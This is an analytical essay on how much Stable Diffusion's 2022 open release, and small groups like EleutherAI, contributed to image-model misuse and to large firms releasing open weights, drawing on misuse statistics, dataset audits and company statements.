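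Stable Diffusion was the first open image generator that came near the best closed systems, worked with English prompts and ran on an ordinary gaming computer. Earlier open generators, including at least one from a group that included a large firm, lacked this combination, which mattered more than any single feature. According to *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal* (Willison, 2022), within a week users had built a free interface for running the model at home, a version for Apple laptops and a prototype Photoshop plug-in, and were turning rough sketches into detailed paintings. DALL-E 2's customers couldn't build such things, because they could only send requests to OpenAI's servers.

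### How long until a substitute

Other developers took about seven months to publish a comparable model. Sber released Kandinsky 2.0 in November 2022, but its images were clearly worse. Kandinsky 2.1, released in April 2023, was about as good as the then-current version of Stable Diffusion by Sber's own measurements. Sber therefore appears to be the first large firm to release an open image model of this quality. The table lists some of the more important later models.

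| Model | Developer | Published | Connection to LAION or Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandinsky 2.1 | Sber | April 2023 | Trained on LAION data, with a form of latent diffusion |
| SDXL | Stability AI | July 2023 | Direct successor |
| PixArt-α | Huawei and several universities | Late 2023 | Reused Stable Diffusion's autoencoder |
| Hunyuan-DiT | Tencent | May 2024 | Reused SDXL's autoencoder |
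| FLUX.1 | Black Forest Labs | August 2024 | Stable Diffusion's original developers founded the company |
| Qwen-Image | Alibaba | August 2025 | Own autoencoder, but a network design from Stable Diffusion 3 |

None of these is independent evidence of what would have happened without the 2022 release. The model in *SDXL* (2023) comes from the same line as Stable Diffusion. Alibaba borrowed a design from Stable Diffusion's developers three years later, even though it had its own data and vast computing resources. It could have built its model without them, though probably not by the same date.

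The length of the delay also depends on which events we assume didn't happen. If the only change were that Stability AI spent its money on something else, the Munich group would still have had a method, a dataset and a smaller working model. LAION had already used between 128 and 400 A100 processors at a public supercomputing centre in Jülich to train its own versions of CLIP, so a non-profit project could get access to hardware on this scale. Runway might also have paid for the training. A delay of three to nine months seems plausible in that case.

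If instead neither LAION nor the Munich group had published anything, a reasonable guess is that an open image generator would have arrived one to two years later, and the delay could have been longer. Somebody could have collected another set of captioned images for the price of a used car, but they would also have needed an efficient method and a reason to give the result away. Such a reason was scarcer than a method. Google had two strong image generators in 2022, but Discover's *Text-To-Image AI* reports that the company declined to release its technology because of the potential for abuse. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 only as a service. Similarly, many firms could build a large language model long before any of them would let the public download one.

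These ranges are judgements, and the result depends heavily on which one is used. In Commey's formula, 14% of the risk the release originally added remains after one year if the expected wait for a substitute is six months, and 51% remains if the expected wait is 18 months.

Mostaque made two claims that are hard to reconcile. In August 2022 he told reporters that the technology would become widespread anyway, which supports the replacement argument. A few months later he told Mercury that "the only people who can build this are the big tech guys and us". He was promoting his company and probably exaggerating. Plenty of start-ups could have raised $600,000, although few would have spent it on a model that competitors could use for free. If his second claim was true, and the big firms were unwilling to publish, then no substitute was coming and Stable Diffusion's release made an enormous difference.

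### "Not this soon"

Casper, Christoffersen and Yew, three MIT researchers, criticised the release in an online essay later in 2022. They accepted that people would probably have got AI tools for making offensive images eventually, but objected that it should not have happened "this soon".

Their argument starts with OpenAI's precautions for DALL-E 2. OpenAI had filtered the training data, hired outsiders to look for problems, screened users' requests and banned people who kept trying to get round the rules. These measures seemed to work. The essay mentions Reddit users whose cleverly worded requests for pornography only got them banned. But OpenAI had also shown that such a model was possible and published many details of how it worked, while its long report on the risks hardly mentioned that others might copy it. Casper and colleagues argued that a company does not prevent misuse by restricting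 its own model if it publishes enough for somebody else to build an unrestricted one. They held OpenAI and Stability AI jointly responsible.

They argued that a delay would have been valuable because regulation and safety research could have caught up a little. They also worried that if an open image generator could follow a closely guarded one in less than five months, much more dangerous systems might spread just as fast. They wanted developers to build narrower models, restrict access to them and publish an honest account of their drawbacks and benefits. They considered the first developer of a new capability the best target for regulators, because fewer developers create new capabilities than copy them.

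The essay overstates how much Stable Diffusion owed to DALL-E 2. Rombach and colleagues published latent diffusion in December 2021, four months before OpenAI's paper, and LAION had been collecting images since spring 2021. Stability AI credited DALL-E 2 as one of several influences, and DALL-E 2's success may have helped attract money and attention. But if OpenAI had kept quiet about DALL-E 2, an open image generator would probably still have appeared within a year or so. The essay's criticism applies better to OpenAI's earlier publications. The first DALL-E prompted Schuhmann to start LAION, and he could not have filtered 50 billion images so cheaply without CLIP.

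Several commenters disagreed with the essay. One objected to the claim that image generators had no clear social benefit beyond entertainment, and asked whether someone in the 1910s could have rejected film on the same grounds, since it was entertaining and useful for propaganda. Another compared the models to cameras, which people also use for sex crimes and which governments don't restrict for that reason. Casper and colleagues replied that they doubted the benefits would ever match the harm to victims. They also said they wanted developers to make a proper case before releasing such models, but were not asking for a ban.

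The first critic also asked for numbers, and wondered if the harm might amount to a hundred victims a year. Casper and colleagues cited a study that found about 15,000 deepfakes online in 2019. The problem was therefore already large, but people had made all of those deepfakes with older tools, so the figure does not measure what Stable Diffusion added. A reader who had been using the model for a week thought realistic fakes were still quicker to make in Photoshop. Casper and colleagues agreed that the simple interfaces were not very worrying, but they were more concerned about newer tools that could adapt the model to a particular person from three to five photographs.

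Mostaque defended open release by saying that most people are decent and that releasing the model would let hundreds of thousands of developers work on countermeasures. He called the opposing attitude "paternalistic". He was right that outsiders would study the model closely, but the people at risk from sexual deepfakes had no say in its release, and few of them would work on countermeasures.

One commenter made the more practical objection that governments should regulate what people do with the technology, as they do with gene editing, and leave its development alone. Making and sharing sexual deepfakes was still legal in many places in 2022, and a law against it would also cover images made in Photoshop. This is a good policy, but it doesn't answer the complaint about speed, because laws take time to pass. The US Congress did not make publishing sexual deepfakes without the subject's consent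 a federal crime until May 2025, almost three years after the release.

That gap can support either side. It suggests that lawmakers needed more warning than they got, but also that delaying the release by six months would have led to little preparation. This is especially so if politicians act only once there are victims to point to, because the law would then have come later too.

Casper and colleagues didn't need to rely so heavily on the point that delay gives people time to prepare, though. If abuse starts a year later, fewer people are victims during that year, even if nobody uses the time to prepare. This is true even if somebody else would eventually have released a similar model. The size of the benefit depends on how many of the people who misused Stable Diffusion in its first year would otherwise have used older tools.

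## Misuse of open image models and how much the first release caused

People have used Stable Diffusion and later image models to make sexual pictures of real adults without their consent, and child sexual abuse images. It is hard to say how much of this would have happened without Stable Diffusion's 2022 release, because people who count these images rarely know which model produced them.

### What the Internet Watch Foundation has counted

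The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British non-profit that finds child sexual abuse images online and gets them removed. It began recording AI-generated cases in May 2023, nine months after Stable Diffusion came out. That autumn its analysts studied one dark web forum where users had posted 20,254 AI-generated images in a month. IWF's *How AI is being abused to create child sexual abuse imagery* (2023) reports that the analysts selected the 11,108 images most likely to be illegal and judged that 2,978 broke British law. Of these, 2,562 looked like photographs.

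The table's 2023 report count comes from IWF, and the 2024 and 2025 report counts come from The Independent's *Reports of AI-generated child sexual abuse imagery soar by 154%* (2026). IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026) gives the 2025 image and video counts. The 2024 image count is an estimate, calculated from the 14% rise in the combined total that IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) reported. The latest count comes from Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026).

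| Period | Reports with realistic AI material | Still images | Videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 42 | no comparable figure | no comparable figure |
| 2024 | 193 | about 7,000 | 13 |
| 2025 | 491 | about 4,600 | 3,443 |
| January to June 2026 | no figure yet | 6,310 | no figure yet |

Reports rose steeply in 2025 while still images fell by about a third, so citing only one of these figures can mislead. The counts also depend on where analysts look. One forum held nearly 3,000 illegal AI images in a single month of 2023, but the IWF acted on only 42 reports of realistic material that whole year.

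The true numbers are almost certainly higher. Analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or the data attached to the file shows that it is, and the best fakes now pass for photographs. IWF also can't see what people keep on their own computers or share through encrypted services. But the number of images is a poor guide to the number of victims, since IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery* notes that some creators make large sets showing the same child.

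AI material is still a small part of the problem. The Star's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026) reports 312,030 confirmed reports of all kinds in 2025, so about one in 640 involved realistic AI images. These images still harm the people shown in them. Some are survivors whose abuse ended years ago, and offenders are now making new pictures of them.

### Which models people used

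David Thiel, then chief technologist of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, told reporters that older versions of Stable Diffusion were "overwhelmingly the software of choice" for making explicit content involving children, according to TribLive. His group had already examined the subject with Thorn, a child-safety charity, in *Generative ML and CSAM* (child sexual abuse material). Thiel's remark is the clearest statement about early misuse. It is an informed judgement without a published count, but nothing else available in 2023 seems to contradict it.

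IWF wrote in March 2026 that open systems "remain the tool of choice" for these offenders. It did not name the systems, and it does not break down its published totals by model.

Better data exist for images of adults. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) found 34,439 derivative models that their creators had tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai, a popular website for sharing image models. Together they had been downloaded 14.9 million times. Most are small add-on files that adapt a base model to one person's appearance. Nearly all of the 100 most downloaded were of women. Some of the people targeted were barely public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

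The researchers then hand-labelled a separate sample of 15,349 derivative models from Civitai and Hugging Face. The table compares those based on Stable Diffusion with those based on Flux, which Stable Diffusion's original developers published in August 2024.

| | Stable Diffusion | Flux |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative models examined | 10,991 | 4,358 |
| Made to depict a real person | 810 (7%) | 1,271 (29%) |
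| Downloads of those models from Civitai | 759,049 | 721,705 |

Flux had been out for about five months when the study's data ended in December 2024, and people had already downloaded its deepfake models nearly as often as Stable Diffusion's. The number of new celebrity models on Civitai also jumped in the month Flux appeared. The newer, better model evidently increased this kind of misuse a great deal, even though people could already make deepfakes with the old one.

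These figures are less precise than they look. The sample includes only models with "Stable Diffusion", "SD" or "Flux" in their names, and a creator who names a file after an actress may not mention the base model at all. For most of the 34,439 celebrity models, the study therefore doesn't show which base model they used. Hawkins and colleagues generated no images themselves, for ethical reasons, so they couldn't test how many of the models produce sexual ones. About 15% had the tag "sexy", but Civitai's rules gave creators a reason to be coy. (Hawkins worked at Google DeepMind during the study, and Google competes with the developers of open image models.)

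Download counts also don't measure how many images people make. One person may download a model and never use it, while another may make thousands of images with it and share them privately.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, December 2023) reported that LAION-5B, the dataset behind Stable Diffusion, contained links to child abuse images. Thiel compared digital fingerprints of the linked files with lists of known abuse images. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online* (2024) gives a count of more than 3,000 suspected cases and a lower count of 1,008. Thiel checked only a subset of the files, so there were probably more (SiliconANGLE, *Researchers find child sexual abuse images in LAION-5B AI training dataset*, 2023). The method also misses abuse images that aren't on those lists.

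LAION withdrew the dataset at once. LAION (2023) stressed that it had only ever distributed links and had developed its own filters. The finding can't have been a complete surprise, though, because 404 Media found public chat messages in which LAION's leaders had earlier acknowledged the possibility.

Eight months later, LAION (2024) released a cleaned version of the dataset, called Re-LAION-5B, after working with IWF, the Canadian Centre for Child Protection and the Stanford group. The Decoder's *LAION releases AI dataset Re-LAION-5B purged of links to child abuse images* reports that LAION removed 2,236 links. Thiel praised the improvements, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Anyone training a new model can now use the cleaned version, but this doesn't change models already trained on the old one.

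The audit uncovered a serious wrong, since the people in those pictures never agreed to have them copied into training collections around the world. But it does much less to explain why Stable Diffusion could produce abuse images. The suspected links made up about one in two million of the dataset's entries. IWF explains that an image model can combine things it has learned separately, so it doesn't need illegal examples to produce an illegal picture. The ordinary pornography LAION left in the dataset probably mattered more, since LAION's software had tagged about 175 million entries as unsuitable. Nobody has tested this by training the same model with and without each kind of image.

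Other developers could have noticed the problem before Stable Diffusion came out. Fortune (2023) reports that Google decided in 2022 not to release Imagen after an audit of the LAION data used to train it found pornography, racist slurs and harmful stereotypes.

### What older tools could already do

Face-swapping software and "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude, existed before 2022, so people could already make fake nudes of classmates or actresses when Stable Diffusion was released that year. The deepfakes of 2019 and the Telegram bot's images came from such tools.

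These tools could alter an existing picture but couldn't create a new scene from a written description. The release therefore added less for people who wanted one fake nude of someone they knew than for people who wanted many invented images. Many of the offenders on the forum that IWF studied are in the second group.

The comparison with older tools gets harder after 2022, because a nudify app may have kept its name and purpose but switched to a new model. Operators had a strong incentive to adopt free diffusion models, which saved them the cost of training their own. We don't know how many did, so it would be wrong to assume that all nudify apps use older technology or that Stable Diffusion is responsible for every image they make today.

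Surveys and reports from victims also don't show how much of the misuse the first release caused, because a child who finds a sexual deepfake of themselves usually doesn't know what software made it. IWF cites a study in 11 countries by UNICEF and two partners, which found that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In Britain, children sent 420 reports of faked or altered sexual images of themselves to a removal service in the first part of 2026, more than in all of 2025.

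Some offenders used neither a nudify app nor an open image generator. Hugh Nelson, convicted by a British court in 2024, turned ordinary photographs of children into abuse images with a commercial 3D design program that had an AI function. One case can't show how common this was, but it does show that not all AI-generated abuse images were made with Stable Diffusion.

### Stable Diffusion 2 and the people who didn't upgrade

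In November 2022, three months after the first public release, Stability AI published Stable Diffusion 2. The company had used an automatic filter to remove most adult images from the training data, and had replaced OpenAI's CLIP, the component that reads the prompt, with one trained on LAION's data. The new model was much worse at generating nudity and worse at imitating celebrities and living artists. Many users were furious about the changes.

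Two weeks later Stability AI published version 2.1 with a looser filter, explaining that the first filter had also removed many harmless pictures of people. By then the users who cared most could easily stay with version 1.5, which Runway had published in October.

Many people kept using Stable Diffusion 1.5 for years, even after newer models came out. At the time of the Oxford study, more than two years after its release, it was still getting over 3 million downloads a month on Hugging Face, against 1.1 million for the main version of Flux. Runway had deleted its copy from the site in August 2024, but other people had uploaded replacements. Most of these downloads presumably have nothing to do with abuse, and some come from software that fetches the model automatically. But they show that a newer model doesn't make people abandon an old one, much as GPT-J still had users after LLaMA leaked.

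Version 1.5 runs on cheap graphics cards, and its training data had no effective filter for adult content. Hobbyists have also built thousands of derivative models for it. Many of these don't work with a different base model, so someone who switches to a newer generator may no longer be able to use them.

It is less clear whether offenders are as loyal to the old versions. Thiel's remark dates from 2023, and in the offender discussions that IWF quoted in 2026, people were excited about new models and complained about how fast the tools changed. The rise from 13 videos to 3,443 in a year also suggests that offenders are using newer technology, since Stable Diffusion 1.5 was built to make still pictures. At the same time, one forum that IWF examined in December 2025 offered 202 derivative models, including some that imitate identified victims. IWF didn't say which base models they needed. Old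 tools are probably still in use, while the most skilled offenders are moving to newer ones.

The failure of version 2 shows that filtering a second version is nearly pointless once people have the first, though some take it as evidence against filtering in general. If Stability AI had filtered the first version, users could have trained the missing content back in, but that took more skill in 2022 than it does now. Hawkins and colleagues doubt that filters achieve much today, because adapting a model has become so easy. Instead of withholding the model, Stability AI could have released a filtered first version, which might still have delayed some misuse and would have kept most of the benefits that Mostaque was promising.

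### Grok and the later baseline

Around the start of 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, xAI's closed AI service, to make sexualised versions of other people's photographs. The Guardian reported a study's estimate that Grok made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. Many showed people in underwear or swimwear and would not have been illegal, but some showed children. xAI restricted the feature after governments objected.

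A defender of the 2022 release could say this proves the harm would have happened anyway. A large company with a closed model let its users publicly do much of what critics feared from an open one, without needing a graphics card or any technical skill.

This is a good argument for harassment of adults in 2026, because somebody who wants to humiliate a woman on X gains little from a four-year-old image generator if a button on the same site can make the image. But it doesn't work for the offenders IWF watches. Users of dark web forums mostly avoided Grok because the company that runs it can identify them, which makes it a poor substitute for a model on their own computer. Some forums also ban people who try it. IWF found one user who posted 16 images and claimed to have made them with Grok, but couldn't verify the claim. Three of the images were illegal, in the least severe category.

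Grok also came more than three years too late to show what would have happened in 2022. It is not wholly independent of Stable Diffusion either, since the first image generator xAI offered through Grok, in August 2024, was Flux.

There is little evidence for the opposite argument, that Stable Diffusion's release in 2022 got people used to unrestricted image generators and so made it easier for xAI to offer one, though it is possible. Elon Musk had commercial and political reasons for loosening the rules. If expectations had shifted across the industry, other closed services should have dropped their restrictions too, yet Hawkins and colleagues wrote in 2025 that filters still made such images harder to produce with closed models. The outcry in January 2026 doesn't suggest that the public had come to accept them either.

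The episode is more useful for comparing what developers can do afterwards. xAI could restrict Grok within weeks, whereas Stability AI tried to change course after three months and its users could ignore the change.

### How much the 2022 release caused

The first release's contribution to the celebrity models on Civitai can be roughly estimated. Suppose that without the release, a comparable open generator would have appeared six months later, which is plausible if Stability AI had spent its money elsewhere. The estimate then depends on whether everything else would also have been delayed.

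If every derivative model had appeared six months later, the total at the end of December 2024 would have equaled the real total at the end of June. Creators uploaded almost 2,400 celebrity models in December. If the five months before were similar, about 14,000 of the 34,439 would not yet have existed, or roughly 40%. This estimate is probably a bit high, because July came before the August jump in uploads.

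If Flux and the later tools had still arrived on time, delaying the first release by six months would have prevented only the early models. About 1,300 models a month appeared on average over the 26 months, and the early months were below average, so the delay would have prevented fewer than 8,000 models, or less than a quarter of the total.

The first method gives more than two thirds if the delay is 18 months, which is conceivable if neither LAION nor the Munich group had published anything. But that would be the combined effect of several publications over more than a year, and Stability AI's release in August 2022 was only the last of them.

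The same reasoning suggests that the first release caused a larger share of the abuse images that IWF found in 2023. If the release had come six months later, the forum in September 2023 would have looked as it did in March, before IWF had recorded its first AI-generated case. Most of the 2,978 illegal images would probably not have existed yet, because older tools could not have produced many of them and closed services blocked such requests. This is fairly strong evidence that the release caused harm early on, although it relies on one forum and on Thiel's account of which software people used.

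By 2026, the first release accounts for a much smaller share of misuse, though any number would be a guess. Large firms have published open image and video models, nudify apps are easy to find, and delaying the first release by six months in 2022 would have made little difference to the tools people now use. The harm to someone whose picture circulated in 2023 doesn't shrink in the same way, because those images are still available.

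## Whether small groups helped cause large firms to open their models

EleutherAI and BigScience may have helped cause large firms to open their models, either by making publication look acceptable (the norm effect) or by leaving behind useful data, tools and skills (ecosystem momentum). The replacement argument leaves out this possibility because it takes the large firms' releases as given. If the small groups did help, they deserve part of the blame and credit for what people do with Llama or DeepSeek.

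Even a slight influence on large firms could matter, because their models are more capable and reach far more people. Suppose there is a 5% chance that Meta would have opened its language models a year later without EleutherAI's example. EleutherAI would then have brought Meta's releases forward by about 18 days on average. Having Llama available 18 days earlier could well do more good or harm than having GPT-J available for several months.

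### What Meta took from EleutherAI

The clearest link is the Pile, the text collection that EleutherAI's volunteers published at the end of 2020. Zhang and colleagues used eight of its 22 parts to train OPT, including Wikipedia, film subtitles, American patents and out-of-copyright books. They left out parts that made training unstable in tests on a small model or that they considered unsuitable for other reasons. They found the Pile "particularly full of duplicate documents" and had to clean it. The rest of OPT's training text came from Reddit and from collections that Meta had used for RoBERTa, its 2019 language model.

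Cottier estimated that EleutherAI's part-time volunteers lost about four weeks to data problems. The Pile probably saved Meta only one to three weeks, because Meta had full-time engineers and could have downloaded most of the eight parts it used from public sources.

LLaMA depended less on the Pile. According to Meta's 2023 paper on the model, 4.5% of the training mix was books, taken from Project Gutenberg and from Books3, a part of the Pile that contained almost 200,000 pirated books. Court records later showed that Meta had also downloaded books from pirate libraries, so Books3 can hardly have saved it more than a couple of weeks. The same paper credits GPT-Neo for rotary embeddings, a way of representing each word's position in a text. Researchers at a Chinese company invented the method and EleutherAI helped popularise it, but Google was also using it by 2022, and Meta would have come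 across it anyway.

EleutherAI's evaluation software runs the same standard tests on different models. EleutherAI lists Nvidia and Cohere among the organisations that use it internally, and Apple used it in 2024 to test its OpenELM models. Large firms could manage without it by writing their own testing code, which might take an engineer a few weeks. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt OpenAI's test procedure themselves for OPT, although they couldn't reproduce GPT-3's published result on one of the tests.

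The software may have mattered more by making it more rewarding to publish models. Hugging Face used it to run a public ranking of open models from 2023, and a firm that released a strong model could get attention there within days. Nobody has measured how much this influenced any firm's decision to publish.

Meta took at least as much from other large firms. To train OPT, it used Nvidia's published code, GPT-2's word-splitting method, and settings that mostly followed OpenAI's paper on GPT-3.

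All of this made Meta's models a little quicker to build, but it doesn't explain why Meta gave them away. The Pile might be a partial exception. Meta wrote in its LLaMA paper that using only public data made the model compatible with open release, and collections like the Pile made it easier to use only public data. The benefit was mixed, though, because authors later sued Meta over its use of their books.

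### The reasons firms gave

Zhang and colleagues wrote that researchers' lack of access to large models was holding back work on bias and toxicity. They also wanted more people to have a say in the ethics of these models and pointed out that every new attempt to copy GPT-3 would use a lot of energy. EleutherAI had written something close to the first reason a year earlier. The footnote that mentions BigScience's plans also names EleutherAI among the few exceptions to the rule that only rich labs had full access.

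Meta's researchers therefore knew about the small groups and shared some of their views. They may have taken those views from academic science, where publishing is normal. Meta had also released BlenderBot, a chatbot with up to 9.4 billion parameters, in April 2020, three months before EleutherAI formed.

By July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, Mark Zuckerberg was also giving business reasons for opening its models. In an essay that month, he wrote that Meta's business wasn't selling access to models, so it lost little by giving them away. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's closed technology the way it had depended on Apple's phones. Fortune (2025) quotes a more idealistic passage, where he argued that open models would spread the benefits of AI and keep power from being concentrated in a few companies.

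DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, came closest to describing a community norm. He told the Chinese business outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that publishing was more cultural than commercial, that it helped attract talented people, and that secrecy gave a company only a temporary lead. DeepSeek's first language model largely followed the design of Meta's LLaMA, so any influence small groups had on DeepSeek probably came partly through Meta.

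In January 2025, days after DeepSeek published R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had been on the wrong side of history about open models. EleutherAI had by then been publishing models for almost four years without OpenAI changing its approach. In August, OpenAI said that its gpt-oss models would help organisations that couldn't afford closed ones, and that it wanted the world to build on American models.

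Companies have good reason to present their motives as generous and little reason to credit a non-profit for their strategy, so these statements are weak evidence either way. What the firms published is more useful evidence. If they were imitating groups like EleutherAI, we would expect them to have released data and code too. Meta came fairly close with OPT. It published the training code and a logbook of problems during training, including at least 35 manual restarts over two months because of hardware failures. Since then, large firms have mostly kept their training data private.

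That pattern fits commercial motives better. Meta makes its money from advertising, which PPC Land puts at $59.36 billion in a single quarter, and a free model can weaken rivals that sell access to theirs. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models. Chinese firms may find it hard to persuade foreign companies to send data to servers in China, and a downloadable model avoids that problem.

### Free help from outsiders in 2023

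The months between LLaMA and Llama 2 offer better evidence for ecosystem momentum. Once LLaMA had leaked, anybody could work on it. Within weeks, a programmer had got it running on laptops, and a Stanford team had turned it into a passable chatbot, Alpaca, for less than $600. In an internal memo that leaked in May, a Google engineer argued that Meta was the winner because people around the world were improving its model for free. Meta released Llama 2 for commercial use in July.

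Meta could therefore see that it benefited from publishing LLaMA, thanks to the work of small teams and hobbyists. But they were improving Meta's own model. EleutherAI's earlier releases had helped to train some of these people and bring them together, which may have made the response faster. Even without those releases, a free model as good as LLaMA would very likely have attracted enthusiasts.

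The leak also left Meta with less to protect, because a firm whose model is already circulating gives up little by officially releasing the next version.

### Meta's change of course in 2026

Meta's commitment to open models weakened before it recovered. In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote that the company would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be 'careful'*). In April 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark and kept the weights private. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* called this a sharp break with the past and suggested that Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself. The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026) also reported that Meta had begun to favour models it could charge for.

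Small groups were still publishing open models in April 2026, but their example wasn't enough to persuade Meta to keep its best model open. If there was a norm of openness, Meta broke it as soon as following it became a disadvantage.

Four months later, on 10 August, Meta returned to open models. It released Muse Glimmer, a family of open models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model. Muse Spark Open followed in October. Meta allows many developers to use it for free, but the licence has what the company calls "limited commercial terms".

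Zuckerberg explained the decision in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*. He argued that it is safest for many people and companies to have powerful AI and be able to check each other, and that the United States has to lead in open models because they will make up a large share of worldwide use. He opposed restrictions on foreign open models and asked the government to make it easier for American firms to train on other models' outputs. He did not credit any small language-model group. The only non-profit he praised for open models was Biohub, the biology institute he founded with his wife.

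Nolan (2026), in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again*, suggests more self-interested motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness would set Meta apart from those companies. Openness would also give Meta a political argument for government support while Chinese open models were getting close to the best American ones.

Chinese competition probably mattered, but Kimi K3 can't explain the whole reversal. Moonshot AI announced K3 only 25 days before Muse Glimmer came out, which is little time to plan and train a new family of models. Alexandr Wang, Meta's head of AI, had also said in April that Meta planned to open future versions. K3 may have affected the timing and the patriotic tone more than the decision.

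Small teams did make the release easier. On launch day, Muse Spark Open worked with many programs for running models, including llama.cpp and vLLM. Llama.cpp began as one programmer's project to run LLaMA on a laptop, and vLLM started at the University of California, Berkeley. A firm that publishes a model today can count on such tools and on people who know how to use them. However, most of this software was developed around Meta's earlier models and would exist even if EleutherAI and BigScience had never published anything.

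### The July 2026 letter

*Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models after Kimi K3 appeared. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (ChinaTechNews, 2026), citing Axios, describes milder options, such as limits on government purchases and security warnings. Companies had reason to take the threat seriously because the administration had in effect forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market in June.

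Technology companies responded on 24 July with an open letter. The first version, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), had 25 signers, including Meta, Microsoft, Hugging Face and Mozilla. It compared open models with the open-source software of the 1980s. The signers accepted that open weights "carry real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need strong models and that outside researchers find flaws that companies with closed models miss. They asked for computing power for researchers and start-ups and public funding for shared datasets and testing tools, and they opposed "premature restrictions".

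EleutherAI was not among the first 25 signatories, but it is listed in Microsoft's later version (2026), as are Nous Research, Prime Intellect, OpenAI and Google. Ai2, LAION and Anthropic are not listed. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) reports that Microsoft organised the letter and that 235 companies had signed by 2 August. The wording hardly changed between the two versions, so the small groups that joined late endorsed a text that others had written.

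They may still have helped make its case. The claim that outsiders find flaws in open models depends on examples of them doing so, and many of those outsiders worked on models from EleutherAI and BigScience. Some people from those early projects had also moved into business. Black Forest Labs, founded by the original developers of Stable Diffusion, was one of the first 25 signers, and CoreWeave, which once lent EleutherAI its processors, signed later.

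The signers also had money at stake. Forlini points out that Nvidia would sell more chips, that Replit, which builds services on other companies' models, would pay less for those models, and that OpenAI had reason to worry about the government deciding which models a company may offer. She doubts that principle was the main motive for any of them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also opposed a ban, but he didn't accept the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and he thought the opposite was at least as likely.

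An academic welcomed the letter in a blog post, *Public Intelligence*, but the letter is about weights, so he or she asked the signers to also support models with open code and open training data. EleutherAI and Ai2 already do roughly that. Large firms have adopted the part of the small groups' practice that suits them and defend it in Washington.

On 4 August, eleven days after the letter, the White House told AI companies about a plan for voluntary government tests of new models before release. The plan exempted American open-weight models but could include them later if their abilities improved sharply, according to *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a summary of American press reports by Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) also reported the exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*. The plan was already nearly complete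 in late July, so the letter may have had little to do with it.

By November, officials had still not restricted Chinese models. *Trump Administration Weighs Forcing US Firms To Disclose Chinese AI use*, a Reuters report published by NDTV, describes a proposal to make American companies disclose when they use them. Airbnb, for example, runs its customer service agent on Alibaba's Qwen. None of the reports on these debates suggests that small groups had much influence on them. If anything, small groups benefited from the large firms' lobbying, because any broad limit on open weights would have applied to small groups too.

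### How much difference the small groups made

The case for influence is strongest in 2021 and early 2022, when most companies kept their large language models private. EleutherAI showed that a group could publish one without an obvious disaster, and researchers at Meta who wanted to do the same could cite that example. The small groups also gave academics and hobbyists years of practice with open models, so large firms had an audience when they released their own. They made open release look like a scientific custom as well as a business tactic, which probably made it harder for governments to restrict.

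On the other hand, Google had published T5 in 2019, and Meta had been publishing models for years. Meta, Nvidia and the Chinese firms all had commercial reasons to want open models. OpenAI returned to open weights after a shock from DeepSeek. EleutherAI published its last very large model in early 2022, and the firms' releases became more frequent after that.

The second account seems more accurate for anything published since 2023. For OPT and the first LLaMA, the small groups may have brought Meta's decision forward by a few weeks or months, mainly by giving its researchers a precedent and a ready-made argument. This estimate is a guess, and a reasonable person could put it at zero or at a year.

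The best evidence for narrowing down this question would be Meta's internal messages from early 2022 and the spring of 2023, showing who argued for publishing and which examples they used. Lawsuits over training data have already made some of the company's messages public. Interviews with the people involved would also help, as Shevlane's did for GPT-2.

Researchers could also check whether large firms are just as willing to publish kinds of model that no small group had published first. If they are, the small groups' example can't matter much. OpenAI released Whisper, its speech recognition model, in 2022, and Meta released Segment Anything, which picks out objects in pictures, in 2023. Neither firm seems to have been following a small group. Two examples don't settle the question, partly because the habit of publishing could have spread from one field to another.

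Release dates alone are a poor guide to whether small groups influenced large firms. Meta released OPT-175B three months after EleutherAI released GPT-NeoX-20B, but it had finished training OPT-175B in January 2022, before GPT-NeoX-20B was public. EleutherAI's model therefore can't have prompted the training, although it could have affected what Meta then did with the weights.

### If large firms stopped publishing

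The firms' commercial motives suggest that small groups had little to do with the strong substitutes available today, which partly supports the replacement argument. But these motives also make the supply of future substitutes depend on business plans, which can change within months, as Meta's did.

Published models can't be recalled, so a small group could still release a chatbot weaker than Kimi K3.1 Pro in 2028 and add very little risk, whatever Meta and Moonshot AI had decided by then. The argument would begin to fail once a small group could release a better model than the firms' last open ones. For general language models that might take years, since small groups can't afford to train such large models from scratch. They would more likely take an old open model and train it further, perhaps on the outputs of a newer closed one. Meta made Muse Glimmer in a similar way, by training small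 models to learn from Muse Spark.

One firm's withdrawal makes little difference. Meta kept its best model closed for about six months in 2026, and Moonshot AI published Kimi K3 during that time. If four developers each had a 30% chance of stopping within two years, and decided independently, the chance that all four would stop is under 1%. But their decisions aren't independent. A terrible attack carried out with an open model, or an agreement between Washington and Beijing, could stop them all at once. If such an event had a 10% chance of happening, the total would be about 11%, nearly all of it from the shared cause. (These percentages are invented for illustration.)

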